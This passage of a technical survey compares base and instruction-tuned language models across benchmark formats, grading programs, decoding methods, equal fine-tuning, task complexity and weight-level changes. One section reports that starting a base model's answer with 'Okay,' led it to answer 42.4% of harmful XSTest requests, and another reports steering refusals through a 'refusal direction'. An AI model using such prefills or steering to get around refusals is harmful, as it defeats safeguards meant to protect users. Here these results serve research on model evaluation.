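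The safest approach is to test models with and without the template. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5 models, measuring how well their preferences match a reference ranking. The instruct version did better than the base version at every model size in both tests, but how much better depended on the template. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter instruct models preferred the reference choice by a much larger margin with the template than without it.

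### Probabilities and written answers

Scoring by probability tends to favour base models, because they are trained to predict text. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compares six base models with their chat versions on tests built from specialist text, using the models' token probabilities. The base models generally did better, and the drop after tuning was largest for Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

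*UrBLiMP* (2025) tests grammar in Urdu with pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The base versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights significantly outperformed the instruct versions. Tuning may have made these models worse at Urdu grammar. Or it may have shifted their probabilities towards the kind of text an assistant writes, while leaving them able to write grammatical Urdu when asked. Testing the Urdu that the models write would help to separate these possibilities.

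Even probability scores depend on how the tester presents the options. In a cloze test, the model sees only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists the answers with letters, and the model picks a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt used both forms to compare base models trained before and after November 2023, adjusting for the compute used to train each one.

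| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze | Newer models' lead, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Under 1 point | 6.8 points |
| ARC | Under 1 point | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag | About 1 point, not significant | 11.4 points |

Newer models were therefore much better at multiple-choice questions but showed no clear advantage in knowledge. Since instruction tuning often includes multiple-choice practice, this format probably favours instruct models in the same way. But the experiment included no instruct models, so it doesn't measure how much the format favours them.

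### Programs that misread correct answers

A program has to find the final result in a written answer, and it can make mistakes. On the first leaderboard, the software cut off a GSM8K answer at the first colon, so a model that began with “Let's work through this:” would lose its whole solution. Hugging Face says this unfairly lowered the scores of many verbose models. Some models, mostly from 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K but did quite well on the harder MATH problems of the second leaderboard.

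The second leaderboard had its own problem with MATH. The solved examples in the prompt used a set phrase before the answer, and the program accepted only answers that used it too. This tends to favour base models, which readily copy a pattern in the prompt, over instruct models that end their answers differently. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user, ChuckMcSneed, asked why that model scored so far below its base version. The leaderboard's staff replied that the model hadn't followed the format, and the program had rejected even mathematically correct answers.

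Changing how a grading program reads answers can greatly change a model's score. In *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, the user MaziyarPanahi pointed out that the leaderboard gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 31% on the hardest MATH problems, while the stored results gave a much lower score. The staff explained that they had fixed a fault in the grading program and recalculated the scores from the same answers. Hugging Face later regraded all 3,751 models with a better program (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). The Sloth paper came out before this regrading, so its MATH scores came from the older grading, which is another reason to doubt its finding that tuning moderately reduces reasoning.

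Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the base and instruct versions of several models in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and marked the answers with two programs. Their scores are pass@20, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 20 answers is correct. The table shows the instruct version's lead in percentage points, which is negative where the base version did better.

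| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The choice of grader explains almost all of the difference for the two Qwen models, but not the large gain for the small Llama model. Math-Verify also makes mistakes. It rejected a correct fraction because the model had used a different formatting command, and both graders rejected the answer "C" when the answer key had the letter in brackets.

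### Opening words and refusals

The first few words of a model's answer can determine whether it reasons at all. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. When they started Olmo-3-7B's answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its score on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model scored 75%. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 72% to 87% when its answers began with "Alright,".

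Their method didn't require knowing the correct answers. They took the 20 openings to which the base model assigned the highest probability on 30 training problems, generated 16 answers per problem with each, and kept the opening that led to the most agreement among the answers. With this opening, Olmo's answers grew from 4,800 tokens to 6,700 on average, but the extra length doesn't explain the whole gain, because the opening still helped when the researchers cut all the answers off at the same length.

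Letting each model start its own answer therefore favours the tuned version, which has learned to begin well. The difference here came from reinforcement learning, not instruction tuning. The result also doesn't hold for every model, since the researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

The same researchers showed that the opening also affects refusals. They used XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones in similar language. When they started the base Olmo model's answers with "I'm sorry", it refused requests of both kinds, including one about stopping a Python program. The opening "Okay," led to harmful answers to 42.4% of the harmful requests. With the full stop and blank line before "Okay", the figure was 0.2%.

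Refusals favour the base version on an ordinary benchmark, because testers usually mark a refusal as wrong even if the model could have answered correctly. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx left the instruct version of Llama-3 8B out of their test on recent news for this reason. On a safety test, refusals favour the instruct version, because a refusal can be the right answer.

### When base models beat their instruct versions

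Munjal and colleagues compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion weights to a trillion, with their instruct versions. On GSM8K without solved examples, most of the base models scored far higher. The largest gap was 32.67 percentage points, for Llama 3 70B. The table shows pass@20 for five of the eight pairs.

| Model | Base, no examples | Instruct, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Instruct, 8 examples |
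|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

But the base models and the instruction-tuned models did not get equal help. For the base models, the researchers used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the 20 most probable first tokens and continues from each one, always choosing the most probable next token. This produces 20 answers with different beginnings, and one of them may lead to a good chain of thought.

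The instruct models instead generated 20 answers by random sampling at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature T, a token with probability p is chosen with a probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.05, each token's probability is raised to the power of 20 before sampling. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, it will produce the first about 3,300 times as often as the second, so most of the 20 answers will be nearly identical. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, 20 independent attempts would almost certainly include a correct one, but 20 copies of one attempt would still have only a 60% chance of being correct. Pass@20 therefore greatly favours the side with more varied answers.

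The researchers also handled written answers differently for the two kinds of model. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out the final answer. The instruct models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format. The researchers used software to repair malformed output, but the format requirement could still have affected the reasoning.

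Something other than ability seems to have affected the scores. Without examples, the instruct version of Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, scored 17 points lower on grade-school arithmetic than the instruct version of Qwen3 0.6B. With eight examples, Kimi K2's score rose to 95.8. The base versions then led in only four of the eight pairs, and the gap between the two versions of Llama 3 70B shrank to under 4 points.

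Munjal and colleagues describe the comparison as controlled, but their limitations section lists using identical sampling methods as future work. Their results are good evidence that base models can solve most GSM8K problems with the right decoding, though they don't show that tuning made the models worse at arithmetic.

To see whether tuned models rely on memorised methods, the researchers used Math-Perturb Hard, a set of 279 MATH problems altered so that familiar solutions no longer work. Kimi K2 Instruct fell from 94.2% on MATH-500 to 76.3%, and Llama 3 70B Instruct from 59.8% to 22.2%. The researchers report no scores for the base versions, which might have fallen just as far. The size of the drop also depends on the grader, as Qwen3 14B's score fell by 38 points with the standard grader and by 16 with Math-Verify.

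They also used MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations such as risk scores and drug doses. Without solved examples, the base version led in six of the eight pairs. The two largest leads, 33 points for Llama 3B and 23 for SmolLM 3B, are unreliable because the published scores for these two unrelated base models are identical in six of the seven categories, which looks like a copying error. The base version led in four of the other six pairs, by 6 to 12 points. The help was again unequal, so even these leads are weak evidence that tuning harmed the models' medical calculation.

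### Giving every model the same training first

Testers can't easily find a prompt that suits every model equally well. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt suggest fine-tuning all the models on the same task before the test. They call the problem “training on the test task”, meaning any training that uses what developers know about how others will test their models. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data, which would raise the model's MMLU score even if none of the questions came from MMLU.

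They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, and fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the amount of computing used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score for guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. The constant θ is how much higher the newer models score than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computing.

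The researchers then trained every model on the same examples, in three passes. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. They also tested the tuned models on five harder benchmarks without adding training data for them. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

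| Benchmark | Before equal training | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH (hardest problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Only the gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH remained statistically significant. The training questions mostly had four options, while those in MMLU-Pro have ten. When the researchers cut each MMLU-Pro question down to four options, the gap after training was also no longer significant.

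In a repeat of the main experiment with 36 instruct and chat models, newer models led older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. The difference again disappeared after equal training. This experiment compares instruct models with one another, not with their base versions.

In another experiment, they came closer to comparing base and instruct models by tuning copies of older base models on the task data. The copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they trained both the copies and the originals further on that data, the difference almost disappeared. Both had by then trained on the same examples, so this mainly confirms that the method can cancel out a known advantage.

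In two direct comparisons, tuned models also had little or no advantage over their base models after both received the same additional training. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024) reports that the base version of Llama-2 13B did better than the instruct version after both were fine-tuned on the same English tasks. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its instruct version and several versions that other researchers had trained to reason. The tuned versions led by 27 points on average before equal training, but the gap nearly vanished afterwards.

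Wang and Heckel first trained each model on one problem, using reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions. They then trained it on the benchmark questions without using the correct answers. The model wrote 32 answers to each question, and the training rewarded those that agreed with the most common result.

The 27-point gap is somewhat uncertain because the scores before training came from other papers, whose test conditions may have differed. The later scores came from Wang and Heckel's own tests, which limited each answer to 3,072 tokens. But after training, the base model overtook several tuned versions, which is hard to explain by test conditions alone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead. DeepSeek had trained it on answers from a much stronger model, so this kind of tuning may have taught it something that the short training could not bring out of the base model.

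### Does the extra training reveal ability or create it?

Equal scores after training don't prove that the models had equal ability before it. Two pupils may do equally well after a year of the same mathematics course because the one who started behind learned more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that practice on a task eventually stops helping, and that they trained every model to that point.

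For MMLU, the training seems likely to have mostly revealed knowledge the models already had. Wang and Heckel point out that the training questions are largely reading comprehension, which could hardly teach a model law or physics. The gap between newer and older models also disappeared on the cloze test, without further training.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The 600,000 mathematics problems are 80 times the 7,500 on which Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx saw reasoning errors keep falling. Training on that scale could easily teach older models skills that newer ones had already learned. The experiment shows that reproducing the newer models' advantage took very little computing compared with pretraining, but it doesn't show that older models had the same mathematical ability all along.

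Wang and Heckel's method gives a model much less to learn from. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Rewarding agreement with the most common answer, which is right here, could bring its accuracy on that question close to 100%. If a wrong answer is the most common, the same training will reinforce it. So most of the gain must come from making the model more consistent in what it could already do.

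Two checks support this. The researchers trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, and the scores were almost the same on both halves. On a medical diagnosis test, they left out the single problem with a correct answer, and Qwen2.5-1.5B then diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Agreement alone doesn't help if the model's responses agree on the wrong answer.

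Ordinary fine-tuning gave less consistent results. Wang and Heckel tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A tester who uses only one dataset could mistake the effect of that data for the model's underlying ability.

### Base models that have already trained on instructions

All these comparisons assume that the base model was trained on little instruction data, which is often no longer true. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Qwen 1.5, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo as families whose developers added instruction data during pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of the pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data mix partly by checking its effect on benchmark scores.

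In *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) collected about 130 million requests with responses in English and Japanese, totalling more than 90 billion tokens. They used different proportions of this data to continue the pretraining of four models with between 1 and 2 billion weights, then gave every model the same ordinary instruction tuning on a million examples. Scores on a chat test rose most as the share of instruction data in the continued pretraining went from 0 to 20%, and levelled off when that share reached around 80%.

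Coding ability depended mostly on the instruction data in pretraining, while mathematics and reasoning continued to improve with ordinary tuning. Comparing one of these pretrained models with its tuned version would therefore make instruction data seem to do little for coding, because the "base" score would already include most of its effect.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues found a similar influence behind the openings that made Olmo reason. Of the artificial reasoning examples in Olmo's midtraining data, 83% began with “Okay”. The researchers replaced “okay” with “chicken”, a word otherwise unrelated to mathematics, throughout a smaller version of this data and repeated the midtraining. When they started the new model's answers with “Chicken”, it scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data.

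"Okay" still worked after the change and had already improved accuracy before midtraining, so the model must have learned some of the association earlier. But the result makes it risky to assume a base model's score reflects only what it learned from ordinary text.

### A fair way to compare one pair

The following procedure would avoid most of these problems when comparing a base model with its instruct version.

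1. Check that the developer made the instruct model from that exact base model, and find out whether its pretraining included instruction data. If the developer released checkpoints between the two, test those as well, so that instruction tuning doesn't get credit for later reinforcement learning.
2. Set some questions aside for choosing the prompts. Try each model with and without solved examples, and with and without the chat template. Spend the same effort on both models. Then use new questions for the real test, and report the results under shared conditions as well as with each model's best prompt.
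3. Use the same decoding method, number of answers, temperature and length limit for both.
4. Score multiple-choice questions by probability and by written answer. Use the same program to read both models' answers, and check by hand a sample of those it marks wrong. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
5. Compare the models question by question, and report the uncertainty.
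6. Give both models the same small amount of training on the task, then test them on questions that were not part of it.

For step 5, let b be the number of questions that only the base model answers correctly, c the number that only the instruct model answers correctly, and n the total. The difference in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

difference = (c − b) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

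Suppose there are 500 questions, with b = 30 and c = 50. The instruct model leads by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 7.5 points. The lead is probably real but could be very small.

If a gap disappears when each model gets its best prompt, it came from the form of the test. If it disappears only after the extra training, what that shows depends on how much the training could have taught. Closing the gap by training on a single problem with an answer is much stronger evidence of existing ability than closing it with 600,000. A gap that remains after both, like DeepSeek-R1-Distill's, is the best sign that tuning has added an ability.

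## How much information tuning adds to a model

Extra training can count as elicitation only if there is too little of it to teach the ability it brings out. But researchers measure the amount in different ways. The argument from LIMA relies on the number of examples, the argument from URIAL on the length of a prompt, and Chen and colleagues' test on which weights may change. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Tomás Vergara-Browne, Darshan Patil and colleagues convert such measures into bits. They ask how long a program has to be to make a given model do well on a given task.

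### Task complexity

A task here is a supply of questions with a rule for scoring answers. A program takes in a question and returns an answer, and its score is the average over all questions. The complexity of task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Such a program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of GSM8K, it would need its own means of understanding English, planning a solution and doing arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A second definition lets the program read a model's weights, θ, free of charge:

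C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

With access to the model, the program can pass it the question and may need to contain little more than a prompt. The difference between the program's length without the model and its length with it is the information the model holds about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, the program is long without the model and short with it, even at high scores.

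The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a particular string, to cover imperfect answers and tasks with an endless supply of questions.

### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on the shortest length. The researchers therefore wrote three kinds of Python script and measured their lengths, not counting standard software libraries.

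1. A prompt program contains a compressed prompt, usually a few solved examples, and puts it in front of every question.
2. A data program contains compressed training examples. When it runs, it unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
3. An adapter program contains the finished weights of a LoRA adapter, the small set of extra weights that LoRA trains.

The programs use the model itself to compress text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the whole text takes

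length = −Σⱼ log₂ p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

This is the pretraining loss with logarithms to base 2. If the model gives every token of a 200-token example a probability of 1/2, the example takes 200 bits. As plain text, at about four characters per token, it would take 6,400 bits. The program therefore needs more bits for a text the less likely the model was to produce it.

For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the smallest LoRA adapter stores 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 131,072 bits, compared with about 268 million for the whole table. One LoRA variant also learns how many bits to use for each number.

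The program's length doesn't include the work of finding it. The researchers trained their mathematics adapters on 395,000 problems, but each program's length includes only an adapter's weights and a short script. Task complexity therefore measures how much information an adaptation contains, which can be small even if finding it took a lot of training.

### What a few thousand bits can do

The main experiments use checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B from the end of the first stage of pretraining. This avoids most of the problem of instruction data in midtraining. The tasks are GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval.

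| Task | Model | Program length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Olmo 3 32B | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| GSM8K | Olmo 3 32B | About 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Translation | Olmo 3 7B | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU |
| IFEval | All three | Just over 10 million | Each model's best |

Without any adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. An adaptation of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, took a model from failing most of the GSM8K problems to solving nearly three quarters of them.

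Most of the program's 4,358 bits are probably the script. Prompt programs generally did best at the shortest lengths, and their script takes 3,704 bits. If this program is one of them, its prompt takes only 654 bits. That makes the result less surprising, since Bigoulaeva and colleagues had already shown how much solved examples can raise a base model's GSM8K score. The new measure shows how little information such examples add.

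Data programs generally did best at middle lengths and adapters at the longest. As a check, the researchers also adapted randomly initialised networks. The best program they found for a random version of Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. On IFEval, the random version scored 26.6% and the pretrained version 68.5%. Some of IFEval's rules, such as avoiding commas, are easy to satisfy without understanding anything.

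Some of the lengths are very loose upper bounds. SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the space needed to store all three billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program appears to be a complete replacement model. According to the paper, the compressed training data takes up about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

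### What post-training does to program length

The researchers then compared pretrained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and one of 25 million bits on IFEval. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible, while post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach it.

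Post-training can shorten the program a model needs for a task by adding information to the model, so a shorter program doesn't show that post-training added little. Suppose a base model needs a 5-million-bit adapter to do well on a task. If the developer merges the adapter into the weights and releases the result as an instruct model, the program no longer has to contain the adapter, and the measured complexity falls by 5 million bits.

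The few thousand bits that one benchmark needs are therefore a poor guide to how much information post-training adds in total. Olmo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, or 180 gigabytes at four bytes per token. That is less than 1% of the size of its 23.7 terabytes of pretraining data, but hundreds of thousands of times larger than an adapter of 5 million bits. Much of the post-training data may be redundant, so 180 gigabytes is a very loose upper bound on the information added.

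The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. This favours the view that training after pretraining adds abilities, because no program that the researchers tried on the pretrained model, including retraining all its weights, brought it near 82.8% on GSM8K. If the model already had those abilities, we might expect one of the programs to have come closer.

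Two things weaken that conclusion. Both models' post-training included data for GSM8K and IFEval, as the paper acknowledges, so training for these tests could explain part of the rise. The paper also counts only the first stage of training as pretraining, so its comparison seems to include SmolLM3's midtraining, which used 3.2 trillion tokens, 85 times as many as its post-training. The extra 24 points on GSM8K may come more from midtraining than from instruction tuning.

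### Replies to the critics

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that scores keep rising with more tuning examples, which they and Lambert took as evidence against the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the definition should include the target score. A short program may be enough to reach 78% on GSM8K, and this is consistent with needing far more information to reach 95%.

The reply is fair, but it concedes a lot. The researchers set no length below which an adaptation counts as superficial and no score that counts as high, because they see no principled way to choose them. Two people can therefore agree on every point of the curve and still disagree about the hypothesis. The researchers also cannot estimate how long a program would have to be to do these tasks without a model, so they assume that the tasks are complex.

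They reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining only the output layer is a poor way to look for a short program. On Olmo 3 7B, it produced neither a short program nor a high score. They also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a change to the last layer can reach it. A prompt changes no weights but affects every layer, and it often works better than retraining the output layer. This answers Chen and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't show how much of the gain in mathematics comes from better reasoning.

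BitDelta compresses the difference between a base model and its tuned version to about one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that would be about 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed training data. Counting the weights that tuning changes can evidently give a very different answer from measuring the information it adds.

### Changing a model only by deleting weights

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with their method, Deletion Tuning, which can set a weight to zero but cannot otherwise change it.

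The method works on the gates in a network's blocks. Each block computes a long list of intermediate numbers and multiplies each one by the output of a gate, which can let the number through or hold it back. During training, every gate weight W has an adjustable number G, and the network uses

W × 1 / (1 + e^(−αG))

in place of W. The fraction lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts G and leaves W alone, while α rises from 1,000 to 10,000 to force a decision. If G is 0.001, the network uses 73% of the weight at the start and over 99.99% at the end. If G is −0.001, it uses 27% at the start and almost nothing at the end. After training, the researchers keep the weights whose G is positive and delete the others.

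In the main reinforcement learning runs, the method deleted under 0.05% of each model's weights. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning of all weights. BBEH is a harder successor to BBH.

| Starting model | Training | Test | Before | All weights tuned | Deletion Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 1.2 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 60.3 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
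| Qwen2.5 3B base | Reinforcement learning | Six mathematics tests | 37.7 | 44.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | Reinforcement learning | Six mathematics tests | 40.2 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B base | Reinforcement learning | Six mathematics tests | 44.4 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Supervised tuning | BBEH | 2.2 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Supervised tuning | BBEH | 8.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
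| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Supervised tuning | MMLU-Pro | 12.6 | 21.2 | 22.3 |

Deletion Tuning matched full fine-tuning at the largest size in each setting but usually fell short in smaller models. The evidence on instruction tuning itself is thin, because most of the experiments used reinforcement learning, and the supervised runs stopped at 3 billion weights and scored low throughout. All the Llama models had already been instruction-tuned, so their results show what further training adds. Part of the gain probably also comes from learning the expected answer format, since an instruct model that solves only 1.2% of grade-school problems is more likely to be giving answers in the wrong form than to be capable of solving so few.

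The paper concludes that post-training can work "by selection alone". The choice of which weights to remove can still carry information, as the holes in a punched card do. For Llama 3 8B, the method deleted about 3.7 million weights, and the compressed list of those weights takes up 8.4 megabytes. That is about 70 million bits, some 16,000 times the length of the program that took Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%.

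Which weights are deleted matters far more than how many. Wanda is a standard method that picks the least important weights without any training on the task. Using it to delete half of Llama 3 8B's gate weights left the model's GSM8K score almost unchanged, at 60.7. Deleting far fewer weights, chosen by training, raised the score to 83.6.

The damage that training does to a model's other abilities doesn't depend only on how many weights it changes. Lu and colleagues tracked the Llama models on six other benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval, during training on GSM8K. With Deletion Tuning, the average score stayed within one point of the starting model's. Full fine-tuning ended 1.3 to 3.1 points lower. Other methods that trained only a small set of weights lost up to 5.4 points, and one of these changed about the same share of weights as Deletion Tuning.

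### Random changes to every weight

In *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), every weight changes, but at random. The researchers added a small amount of noise to all the weights of a trained model, tested the result, and repeated this hundreds or thousands of times. They measured how often a random change ε improves the score by at least m:

density(m) = probability that score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m

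In a small model, almost every random change to the weights does harm. None of 500 random changes to the Qwen2.5 Instruct model with half a billion weights matched or beat its original GSM8K score, while 64% did for the version with 32 billion weights. A change that helps with one task often hurts another, so the improved models are specialists. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood dense with useful specialists a thicket.

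They then turned random changes into a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, scores each on 200 training questions, keeps the best 50 and takes a vote among their answers to each new question. The table shows some results for the base version of Olmo 3 7B. The reinforcement learning column gives the scores for GRPO, a common method, using about as much computing for training.

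| Test | Base model | Base model, 50 votes | Reinforcement learning | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 85.0 |
| MATH-500 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 52.0 | 59.3 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 29.1 | 39.1 | 58.5 | 40.5 |
| Ordering the sentences of a story | 24.1 | 42.2 | 62.2 | 64.5 |

The comparison gives RandOpt an advantage, because RandOpt took a vote among 50 answers while the model trained by reinforcement learning gave only one. Voting alone accounts for nearly all of RandOpt's gain in programming, but for only 5 of the 28 points it gained on MATH-500.

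The number of weights that tuning changes is a very poor measure of how much information it adds. RandOpt changes every weight, but a computer can regenerate each of its random changes from a seed, the number that started the random sequence. Picking one change out of 5,000 therefore takes log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits, and picking 50 takes at most 615. Deletion Tuning changes very few weights, but describing its changes takes tens of millions of bits.

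A few hundred bits can't hold a general method for solving competition problems, so RandOpt must rely on something the model learned in earlier training. This is strong evidence for elicitation, at least for gains of this size. Gan and Isola leave open how far the method can extend the original model's abilities, and they report that the gains level off as the number of random changes grows. They also measured the density around instruct models rather than base models, although the Olmo results show that random changes can help a base model too.

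A toy experiment hints at where thickets come from. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue many kinds of curves, including sine waves, square waves and straight lines. The network continued straight lines unreliably, but some of 1,000 random changes to it made it do so well. Random changes to an untrained network produced nothing useful, and a network trained only on lines was already so good at them that random changes could not improve it. Pretraining on varied material seems to make many behaviours easy to reach, an idea similar to the superficial alignment hypothesis for text.

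The researchers also checked how much of the improvement came from format. On GSM8K, RandOpt raised Qwen2.5 3B Instruct's score to 86.7% under a strict marking program. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had already found the right number but put it in the wrong form. On another 12.3%, the original model had the wrong number and RandOpt corrected it. RandOpt also got 0.7% wrong that the original model had got right. About three fifths of the newly accepted answers were therefore format corrections. The rest were new solutions, though some may have come from the vote rather than from the changed weights.

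### What changes inside the network

Another way to judge the size of a change is to see which parts of the network it affects. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base versions of Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2 with versions that had only instruction tuning, which separates the effect of instruction tuning from that of later stages.

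At each layer, they measured how similarly the two versions arrange a set of texts, with 1 meaning identical arrangements. For OLMo 2 32B, the similarity stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. In models they fine-tuned themselves, the weights near the output also changed most. A change of style would produce this pattern, since the last layers turn the network's internal state into a choice of words.

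But the layers that change most aren't necessarily the ones where change is most useful. Zhao and colleagues split the layers into five blocks and trained LoRA adapters on only some of them. On GSM8K, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% when only one of the inner blocks was trained, and 28% with adapters on every layer. Training only the last block of the 1-billion-weight model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. If mathematics scores depended only on output style, training the last block should have given a better result.

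The absolute scores should be read with caution. The best result for the 32-billion-weight model was 32%, lower than for the 7-billion-weight one, so something other than mathematical skill probably held the scores down. In another test, the researchers swapped blocks between the base and tuned versions, which changed OLMo 2 13B's score on MMLU by at most 0.3 percentage points. These differences are small enough to be noise, though Zhao and colleagues see a pattern in them.

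In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what a model's internal states represent. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and recorded its internal state at each word and layer. They then replaced one state at a time with the matching state from a true statement about Paris. If the answer moved from "false" towards "true", that state carried relevant knowledge.

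For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of influential states in the base and post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The method sets the weaker half of the scale to zero, which hides small differences, but the main locations stayed the same. States from the base model also worked almost every time in the post-trained model, so post-training had kept the old representations of facts. It had apparently added some new ones too, because states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model.

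The researchers also found that the base and instruct models represent truth in similar ways. In each model, they averaged the internal states for true statements and for false ones, and took the difference as a "truthfulness direction". A detector built from the base model's direction classified statements as true or false from the instruct model's internal states about as well as one built from the instruct model's own direction.

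The base model's refusal direction, by contrast, had little effect on the instruct model. Adding it to the instruct model's internal states made the model refuse only 8 of 100 harmless requests, whereas adding the instruct model's own direction made it refuse all 100. But in a version trained with instruction tuning alone, the base model's direction produced 85 refusals, so some of the base model's refusal mechanism may have survived that stage. Du and colleagues did not study instruction following, which they found hard to define and to test in a base model. Their results support the view that tuning leaves simple facts largely in place, but don't cover reasoning.

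### From a small change to an unchanged ability

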